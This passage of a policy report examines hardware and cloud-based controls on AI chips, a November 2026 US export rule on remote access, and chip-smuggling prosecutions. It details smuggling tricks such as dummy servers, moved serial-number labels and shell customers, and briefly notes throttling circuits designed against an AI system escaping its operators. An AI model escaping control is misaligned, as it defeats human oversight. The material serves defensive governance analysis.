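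Nvidia's technical description does not explain how the tool locates a chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the tool uses server data and communication delays, which would make it similar to the landmark method.

The decision badly weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, because the largest supplier now requires it of some customers. Coverage is still modest, since the tool monitors just over 100,000 chips, about as many as a single very large cluster contains. The requirement leaves out other foreign buyers, including the distributors and shell companies that smugglers often use.

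A customer could also stop running the program. The consequences would depend on Nvidia, which has not disclosed any penalty or enforcement procedure, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out. Nvidia could effectively penalize the customer by refusing to sell it more chips, which would require neither a court nor any change to the hardware. This is an example of what Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting.

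In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, said his company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval. He also worried that the new American rules would slow business with honest customers who had already passed background checks.

### Operating licences that expire

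A chip that only reports still relies on a person to respond. An operating licence removes that step. It is a signed permission that the chip's holder must keep renewing, and the chip stops working if the permission lapses, much as a prepaid electricity meter cuts the power when the credit runs out.

The owner sends the chip's identity to a licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that names the chip and states an expiry date or an amount of computation. The owner loads the licence, and the chip's firmware checks the signature. The chip then counts down as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or runs at a low speed until the owner loads a new licence. Researchers call this "offline licensing" because the chip needs no internet connection. Someone could bring the licence to it on a memory stick.

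*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version of such controls. The design needs a chip that runs only firmware signed by its maker, stops the owner from reinstalling older firmware, and has secure memory to track its licences. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all these features, and Petrie estimated that existing chips could support licensing within a year. He accepted that physical attacks could defeat a firmware version, but thought they would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

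The great strength of an operating licence is that the chips slow down when it expires, even if the owner disconnects them from the network, ignores the authority's letters or moves them abroad. An owner can defeat a remote kill switch by unplugging a cable, because the switch works only if a command reaches the chip.

A licence can also cap compute. For example, a company might have a cluster of 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. The authority could hold the cluster to 10^26 FLOP by giving each chip an allowance of 5 × 10^21 operations, which would last about 145 days. But if the company obtained another 20,000 chips with the same allowance, the two groups could reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP together. The authority would therefore have to add up the allowances across all the licences held by a company and its subsidiaries.

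Shorter licences limit what a thief can gain. If someone stole that cluster with 90 days left on its licences, it could still perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold. With 30 days left, it could perform about 2.1 × 10^25. Shorter licences also make lawful users depend more heavily on the authority. If the authority's computers failed for a week, customers whose licences ran out that week would be unable to use their chips. A grace period would help them, but it would give the thief the same extra time.

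In May 2025, Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking part.

Intel has sold server processors with features that stay off until the buyer loads a paid licence, which shows that chips can check licences. But this is little evidence of how well the check would resist a determined state or company, because a developer who bypasses a compute cap could gain a frontier model, rather than just save a fee.

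### Limits on networking

Another way to restrict training is to limit how chips connect. A large training run splits its work across thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results over very fast links. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a "fixed set", in which each chip would communicate at high speed only with a group of chips chosen in advance.

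A group of 256 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would need about 31 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A university or hospital could still do a great deal with 256 chips, and the authority would not have to monitor what they ran. The limit also does very well on the test of inaction, because it stays in place without renewal or command.

The United States tried a simpler version in 2022, when it restricted chip exports partly by the speed of the chips' links. Nvidia responded by making chips for China with slower links but most of the same computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips, which suggests that good engineers can work around a moderate limit. A fixed set would be much stricter, but developers are also learning to train with less communication. In 2023, Google DeepMind tested DiLoCo, a method in which eight groups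 of chips exchanged data 500 times less often than usual with no loss of quality. The model was small, so the test doesn't show that the method would work as well for a frontier run, but a networking limit could become weaker as training software improves.

### FlexHEG

An operating licence controls only whether a chip may run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let a chip enforce more detailed rules. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

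FlexHEG puts a second processor, the guarantee processor, alongside the AI chip. It monitors how the owner uses the AI chip and can block work that breaks a rule. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. If someone opens the enclosure, the device could erase its secret keys, and then could no longer prove anything to an outsider or accept a new licence.

The rules would be in software, so the parties could update them after the chip ships. One rule might stop a training run at 10^26 FLOP. Another might let a developer prove, without revealing a model, that it had passed a safety test. The design would be open source, so a suspicious buyer or a rival government could check it for hidden functions.

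This flexibility is useful because compute thresholds go out of date, and a government could not replace every chip each time it wanted a lower threshold. But the buyer has to trust whoever can update the rules. Petrie and colleagues propose that updates could require several parties' consent, which would protect the buyer better but make it harder to tighten a rule quickly.

### Slowing a chip down

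Stopping a chip completely can do a lot of damage if the chip is also doing harmless work. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) designed circuits that would slow AI work gradually. They were mainly concerned about an AI system escaping its operators' control, but a regulator could use the same circuits against a human owner.

The design restricts the chip's memory but not its arithmetic units. AI chips spend much of their time moving numbers between memory and those units, so they slow down sharply when the numbers arrive late. Ma and Forzani tested the idea on a simulated Nvidia A100 running parts of several language models.

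The effect depended on the task. When a language model reads a prompt, it reuses the same data many times, so cutting the L2 cache, a shared on-chip memory, to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80%. When the model writes its answer one piece at a time, the size of the cache hardly matters, but making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance by 80%. That slowdown had almost no effect on reading the prompt. A regulator could in principle slow down one kind of work much more than another.

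The extra circuitry is very small, and performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. These results come from a simulator, though, and from running models instead of training them. Training uses large matrix calculations similar to those used to read a prompt, so it would probably slow down too, but this hasn't been tested.

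Like a kill switch, this design depends on a signed command from a trusted authority. The chip runs at full speed until the command arrives, and Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an adversary might block it. A legislator could fix this by combining throttling with an operating licence, so that the chip runs slowly unless it has a valid licence. If a hospital's licence expired by mistake, its systems would keep running at perhaps a fifth of their normal speed. At that speed, an unlicensed training run planned for three months would take more than a year.

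### How close each control is to use

| Control | If the owner does nothing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The checker receives no proof | Available on recent Nvidia chips |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia stops receiving data | In use on more than 100,000 chips |
| Delay-based location check | The chip's location stays unconfirmed | Working demonstration on H100s |
| Operating licence | The chip stops or slows down | Published firmware design |
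| Fixed set | The networking limit stays in place | Proposal |
| FlexHEG | Depends on the rule in force | Published design |
| Throttling on command | The chip keeps running at full speed | Simulation |

Chip controls that report activity are much further developed than those that block it. Ma and Forzani describe existing work on enforcement inside chips as mostly policy proposals that engineers could not yet build. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a worldwide system for pausing large training runs, concede that many of the hardware changes it would need are not ready.

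Even a finished design would control only the chips that had it. Suppose every new chip had an operating licence from 2028 and the world's stock doubled each year. By 2031, seven-eighths of all chips would have the control. The rest would be chips from before 2028, and 100,000 older chips as fast as an H100 could together exceed 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Firmware updates could add licensing to some older chips, but only if their owners installed them. To restrict the older chips, a government would have to find them and pressure the companies that run them.

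## The case for regulating cloud providers and data centres

Many companies that run AI chips rent them to others. These cloud providers can cut off a customer in minutes without altering any hardware, and they know how many chips each customer is using because they charge for them. Supporters of regulating cloud providers and data centres want the law to make use of this control and information. A developer that doesn't own enough chips for a large training run has to rent them, so a government might prevent the run by controlling the companies that can rent out thousands of chips at once.

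### What makes a good gatekeeper

Kraakman, whose work on managers' liability came up earlier, developed the general theory in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, as a pharmacist does by turning away a forged prescription. Kraakman thought the law should turn to gatekeepers only where penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter enough misconduct. This then works if the gatekeeper can detect the breach at a reasonable cost, if its refusal stops the breach, and if it loses more by helping than by refusing.

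The best argument for using cloud providers as gatekeepers is that smaller penalties can deter them, because they gain less than developers do from an unlawful training run. Suppose a developer expects to gain $1 billion from such a run, using 20,000 rented chips for 90 days. At $2 per chip per hour, the rent comes to about $86 million. If a quarter of that is profit, the provider gains about $22 million. With a one in six chance of punishment, deterring the developer takes a penalty of more than $6 billion, while about $130 million is enough to deter the provider.

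The developer could offer the provider a share of its gain. But an extra $100 million would more than double the price of the rental, and an auditor could find the payment in either company's accounts.

The case for regulating cloud providers is weaker where it relies on them to refuse customers, because a refusal prevents a breach only if the customer can't get the compute elsewhere. If nine providers turn a developer away and a tenth accepts it, the nine lose business and the training run still happens.

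### Know your customer

Two papers applied this idea to AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checks on anyone renting more than a set amount of compute, modelled on the rule that banks must establish who their clients are before handling their money. The provider would verify the customer's identity, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that the scheme covered frontier developers and left most other customers alone.

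Egan and Heim argued that regulating cloud providers would give a government finer control than restricting chip sales. An exporter can't easily get a chip back once it has sold it, but a cloud provider can end a rental at any time. A provider can also rent 500 chips to a customer but refuse to rent 50,000 to the same customer.

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) widened the provider's job to four roles in *Governing Through the Cloud*. As a securer, it would protect its data centres and the models in them from theft. As a record keeper, it would track who used how much compute. As a verifier, it would check customers' claims, such as that a run had stayed below a cap. As an enforcer, it would refuse or cut off customers who broke the rules. Heim and colleagues argued that providers could do much of this without reading customers' data, because they can tell from information they mostly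 already hold whether a large job is training or running a model and how much compute it has used.

Governments took up the record-keeping role first. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was meant to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked a year later. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A voluntary scheme protects providers that want to report a customer, but it gives no incentive to those that would rather keep the customer's business.

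### The American rule of November 2026

The US government went much further with the interim final rule that extended chip licensing to five more countries and took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The rule makes the supply of chips to a data centre depend on who rents the chips, but it doesn't require providers to report training runs.

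The main provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

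Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of a group of chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them pass the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five racks of 72, would also be enough.

Suppose a supplier wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Osaka that already rents 800 to a company from Shanghai. Those 800 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million. The supplier needs a licence for all 2,000 new chips, even if the centre intends them for Japanese customers, because the licence depends on where the chips are going, not on who will use them. This gives the data centre a strong reason to turn down the Shanghai company.

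Several provisions make the threshold harder to avoid:

- Data centres that share work as a single system count together, even if only a digital network joins them. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies have passed the threshold.
- Renting to a middleman also counts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.
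- The duty continues after the sale. If the Osaka centre had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips and later rents 800 to one, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, for which the centre itself needs a licence.

The supplier must tell the buyer about this last duty at the time of sale, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

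### What a supplier has to know

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid liability by choosing not to confirm what it already strongly suspects. But BIS's *Know your customer guidance* normally lets an exporter rely on what its customer says unless it sees a warning sign. Under the stricter November rule, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone from a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use until the supplier resolves the doubt.

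This deals well with Hamilton's problem of inaction, because a data centre's silence can stop its next delivery of chips.

Data centres that were already serving covered companies when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Morrison Foerster quotes the penalty for those that don't as "future export restrictions". This is outcasting, since BIS doesn't need a court order against a company in Jakarta if it can stop that company from buying more chips.

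The deadline applies to centres that provide a "significant" volume of compute, which the rule doesn't define. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that the term probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. This reading is sensible, but a centre with 600 rented H100s can't be sure whether the deadline applies to it.

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for. To use the exemption for buyers with American parent companies, the supplier must file a monthly report naming the parties, the end users, the product and the quantity, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). The exemption doesn't extend to section 744.24, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but still needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese customers.

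### What 12 million TPP can train

TPP measures speed, while the thresholds in the European and state laws count total operations. To compare them, divide 12,000,000 by 16, the bit length of the arithmetic common in training. The result is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40% utilisation, the chips would actually perform 3 × 10^17:

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days

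A covered company just under the limit would therefore need a little over a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could at best halve those times, because an H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

This is a tight limit on the largest runs, but a company can train a strong model with well under 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. It would take 758 of these chips about five months to supply that many hours.

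A customer that divides its work between providers can do much more. Section 744.24 counts covered companies' access at one data centre, or at several linked ones, but doesn't add up what one customer rents around the world. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres. No centre exceeds the threshold, yet the developer has 7,000 chips, which at the same utilisation could perform 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks.

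Using those chips for a single training run would be difficult, though methods such as DiLoCo, which needs far less communication between groups of chips, make it easier. The developer's software might make the ten centres count as "linked" under the rule, but their operators might not know. For other work, the developer wouldn't have to link the chips. It could use one site to generate synthetic data, another to test small models and the rest to serve customers.

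The same counting method can catch companies that are much less concerning. If ten small Chinese firms each rent 80 H100s from one data centre, the centre passes the threshold, although none of the firms could train a frontier model on 80 chips.

Banking rules suggest a partial solution to customers splitting their rentals among providers. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to a central office, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is itself a crime. Providers could similarly report customers whose rentals are well below the limit to one authority, which would add up each customer's rentals. If deliberate splitting were banned, prosecutors could also charge individuals for it. The November rule instead leaves each supplier and data centre to calculate totals on its own.

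### How much compute Chinese companies rent abroad

No government publishes a total, and the available figures are indirect. In January 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $12 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it ($6.8 billion) outside China. Some of the foreign spending would have served TikTok's users abroad, so the figure doesn't show how much was meant for training models.

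In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had rented access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The chips are housed in 32 racks and have an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the new threshold. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks, which would let one customer using one data centre cross the European threshold several times a year.

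Trade figures are harder to interpret. The share of Nvidia's revenue from customers with billing addresses in Singapore rose from 8% to 22% after the US controls began, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. But Nvidia has said that customers centralise their invoices in Singapore and that it ships very little there. The increase could reflect a lot of renting by Chinese companies, American cloud companies billing their Asian purchases through Singapore, or both.

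These figures show that renting was a major route to advanced chips, but they don't support a reliable estimate of its share. Without one, there is no public baseline for later figures, which makes the November rule hard to evaluate.

### The Remote Access Security Act

It is unclear whether BIS had the power to make all of the November rule. Congress gave it authority over exports, and a data centre that rents out a chip doesn't send the customer any goods. BIS had held for nearly twenty years that providing computing power was not an export, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill to change the law, apparently because it thought the change was needed.

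That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network as it regulates exports of those items. The House passed it in January 2026. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a Senate version, S. 3519, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the bill was among the proposals that several lawmakers hoped to attach to the yearly defence bill. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

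The rule's requirements for companies that ship chips seem fairly safe from legal challenge even without the act, since shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export. The requirements for data centres that already have their chips are more vulnerable. WilmerHale points out that the rule requires these centres to get a licence within 90 days without identifying which prohibition the licence would lift. A court could strike down that part and leave the rest.

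BIS has also reinterpreted its November 2023 licence requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The text covers chips "for an entity" of this kind. BIS now says this always included chips in a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the compute, and it has advised anyone in breach to report themselves. A centre with 500 H100s that rents 300 to a Chinese company is well under 12 million TPP but would fall under the 2023 requirement as BIS now reads it. The National Law Review mocks the claim that the ban existed all along. Companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice have good reason to object, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that they broke the 2023 rule wilfully.

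The act might also close a large gap in the November rule, which doesn't apply to chips in American data centres because they have not left the country. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the act as covering remote access to any item subject to the export regulations. Those regulations already apply to goods inside the United States, so BIS could probably use the act to write rules for American providers too.

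### Shell customers

A know-your-customer check depends on the provider's ability to find out who the customer is. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese company had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. When American scrutiny increased, the data centre, which was supposed to vet the customer, helped it pass the check by asking it to use a Malaysian company instead. The customer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

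The November rule is meant to catch this arrangement. The check must include indirect ownership and control, and BIS says it drafted the test with restructurings and spin-offs in mind. But someone still has to find the real owner. To test how well this works, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers for *Global Shell Games* (2014) and emailed more than 3,700 businesses around the world that set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these businesses should identify their clients, but nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any.

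The result is a reason for caution about relying on written standards, although cloud rentals should be easier to police. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars, and the seller may never hear from the buyer again. A customer renting 700 H100s pays about $1 million a month at $2 per chip-hour, and its engineers deal with the provider throughout the rental. The provider therefore has time to notice that a new company with three directors and no products is paying for a very large training run, though it may not want to ask about it.

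### What the provider has to see

Customers have good reasons to keep their work private from a cloud provider. A hospital's records are confidential, and a developer may rent from a company that competes with it. A provider that checks identity and counts chip-hours learns little more than it would from billing the customer, but checking what the customer is computing is much more intrusive. Some recent Nvidia chips can also keep a customer's data encrypted during processing, so the provider may be unable to read it.

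The November rule moves some way towards the more intrusive kind of check. It exempts data centres that serve covered companies only if those companies use the computing for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. The definition excludes systems that generate text, images or software. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent thousands of H100s to recommend products but not to train a chatbot. To rely on the exemption safely, the supplier and the data centre need some assurance that the retailer is still using the chips only for recommendations, and a contractual promise is weak evidence of that.

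### Companies that own their chips

A gatekeeper has to be independent of the wrongdoer. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside provider can refuse them service. Google's cloud division could hardly police the company's own AI researchers, because it would share the gains from a breach of the rules.

The next independent company up the supply chain is the chip seller. Nvidia can refuse to supply Meta, but it can't see what Meta does with chips it already has. Google designs its own AI chips, so the nearest independent companies that could refuse to supply it are manufacturers such as TSMC, which know even less about the training runs. Rules for cloud providers are therefore most useful against developers that rent computing power, including many start-ups and foreign companies. For the richest developers, governments need rules that apply to the firm, its managers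 or its chips.

### Who controls the foreign provider?

A company that runs a data centre in Malaysia is outside the reach of American courts. The November rule therefore puts pressure on its suppliers, since a data centre that loses access to Nvidia's newest chips will find it hard to compete. NDTV Profit reported that Nvidia has added its own restriction and will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, the same share that BIS uses to interpret the 2023 rule. Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, will help show where foreign providers' chips are, but not who is renting them.

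This pressure depends on the centre wanting more chips. A centre that plans to expand every year has a lot to lose, but one that has already bought all it needs can accept the loss of future supply and keep its Chinese tenants for the rest of the chips' useful life, perhaps four or five years. It could also buy its next chips from Huawei, in which case the rule would have pushed a customer towards the Chinese industry without ending the rentals.

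According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the US government may also punish countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports from them or putting companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The article also reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysian officials can inspect a building in Johor and fine its owner, which BIS can't do on its own. But their cooperation is a political choice, and a country that earns a lot from data centres may be reluctant to drive away their tenants.

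## Can violations be detected and pinned on someone?

An inspector who gets into a foreign warehouse still has to tell whether the servers there are the ones on the invoice. In December 2025 a US Commerce Department officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a large purchase of servers containing Nvidia chips. Prosecutors say the officer saw non-working replicas and the real servers were already in China.

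A court can't punish a firm, manager or cloud provider until someone learns of the breach and can show who is responsible. Chip-level controls reduce this problem, but someone still has to notice when an owner tampers with them. Compute thresholds are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence on detection comes from chip smuggling.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The press release, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, describes the alleged scheme:

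1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers in its own name.
2. Super Micro delivered the servers to Company-1, often by way of Taiwan.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to buyers in China.
4. The defendants and Company-1 gave Super Micro false documents that named Company-1 as the user.

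Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), that was one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned over the period. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That figure covers only those weeks, so it isn't an estimate of everything the group diverted.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that suggested Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

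For an audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. Prosecutors say it used some of them again for the Commerce Department's visit in December. Beforehand, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker allegedly using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moving them onto the dummy servers.

In written testimony to a House committee in 2025, policy researcher Gregory Allen described how smugglers who heard that an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. He cited a December 2024 investigation by The Information. Reading the labels would not have exposed the replicas, but switching on a few servers chosen at random probably would have.

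### What Sun admitted and what Liaw denies

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he made the plea under a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea.

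Judge Edgardo Ramos set a court date of 2 November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. A month after that date, The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* still reported that Liaw denied guilt and mentioned no trial or verdict.

Sun's plea is good evidence that a conspiracy existed, since he admitted joining it, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or ordered. The claims about Liaw and Chang remain allegations until a court decides them.

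Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its chief executive says the defendants deceived the company, and the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive's wife knew* (Morales, 2026) reports that shareholders suing the company argue that another former executive must have known. She faces no criminal charge, and the company disputes the suit. Executives would find it hard to overlook a customer that brings in 5% of the company's revenue, but they could know about the customer without knowing that its paperwork is false.

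The same facts can help prosecute an individual and defend the company. If the compliance team placed holds and two managers removed them by deceit, that is strong evidence against the managers, but it also suggests that the company tried to obey the law. Shareholders still lost money, as ServerNews reports that Super Micro's market value fell by about $6 billion after prosecutors announced the charges.

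### Other smuggling cases

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) compares the Super Micro case with three other American prosecutions and finds much the same method in each. A front company buys the chips, false documents hide the real buyer, and the goods usually pass through Southeast Asia.

In Tampa, Florida, the front company was Janford Realtor. Prosecutors say it exported 400 Nvidia A100s through Malaysia and Thailand and received $3.89 million from China. In the Texas case, which investigators called Operation Gatekeeper, Hao Global bought H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad labelled as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025, and prosecutors charged two more men that December. In the newest of the four cases, Greg Lui's company, Earthmade Computer,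 allegedly sent servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reported his arrest.

Other governments have brought cases too. Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, including Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager whom they called the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. In October, Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers declared as electronic components at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*.

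| Case | Accused | Value | Stage reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Three men | $390 million of servers | Charged with fraud | Anonymous tip |
| ALX Solutions, California, August 2025 | Two people | Tens of millions of dollars | Arrested and charged | A US officer in Singapore couldn't find the declared buyer |
| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | Four people | $3.89 million in payments | Charged | Unclear; agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s |
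| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas, 2025 | Three people and Hao Global | $160 million of chips exported or attempted | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty | Unclear; agents seized some of the chips |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | Three people | $2.5 billion sold to the intermediary | One guilty plea, one denial, one man yet to appear | Unclear; internal audits had raised doubts |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | Nine people | 130 B300 servers | Charged | Unclear |
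| Earthmade, California, October 2026 | Greg Lui | $300 million of servers | Arrested and charged | Unclear |
| Kuala Lumpur airport, October 2026 | No charges announced with the seizure | RM49.5 million of chips | Seized | Customs inspection |

In the cases where the table clearly shows how a violation was detected, a tipster, an officer visiting an address, or a customs inspector opening a crate noticed something. The record is biased because successful smugglers don't appear in it. It also shows that investigators can sometimes reach the people behind a shell company, although this can take years. According to the Super Micro indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, about two and a half years before the charges.

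The Commerce and Justice departments reported 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration in a joint statement, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Commerce's monitoring prompted the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies wrongdoing.

### Settlements with companies

The largest corporate penalties of these years concerned the tools for designing and making chips, not AI chips themselves. In July 2025 Cadence, an American company that sells chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that had bought through an alias. Prosecutors quoted an email in which the company's head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. They announced no charges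 against individuals alongside the plea.

In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC through a Korean subsidiary. That was twice the value of the shipments, the most the civil penalty rule allows.

These settlements came from identifiable companies that had offices, money and years of email for investigators to read. The Commerce Department says its export penalties have risen 18-fold compared with the Biden administration, but two or three settlements of this size can account for much of such an increase, so the figure doesn't show that detection has improved as much.

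A settlement does not have to identify a culprit, since a company can admit that its staff broke the rules without anyone proving which manager intended the violation.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the newest broad estimate of the AI computing power smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" and a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

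Epoch AI's estimate starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and investigative reporters describe as diverted or missing, then allows for undetected smuggling. The documented total is therefore close to the bottom of the range, and the rest depends on judgement about what remains hidden. About 45% of smuggled compute has been publicly documented if the median is right, and less than 20% if the top of the range is right. The chance of punishment is lower still, because some of the documentation is news reports about people who have not been charged.

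CNAS (2025), an American think tank, earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Both ranges are wide, but even their low ends imply more chips than a few suitcases could hold.

Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to 80,000 chips. The gap can help investigators decide where to look, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries often record the same trade differently, especially when goods pass through a free zone.

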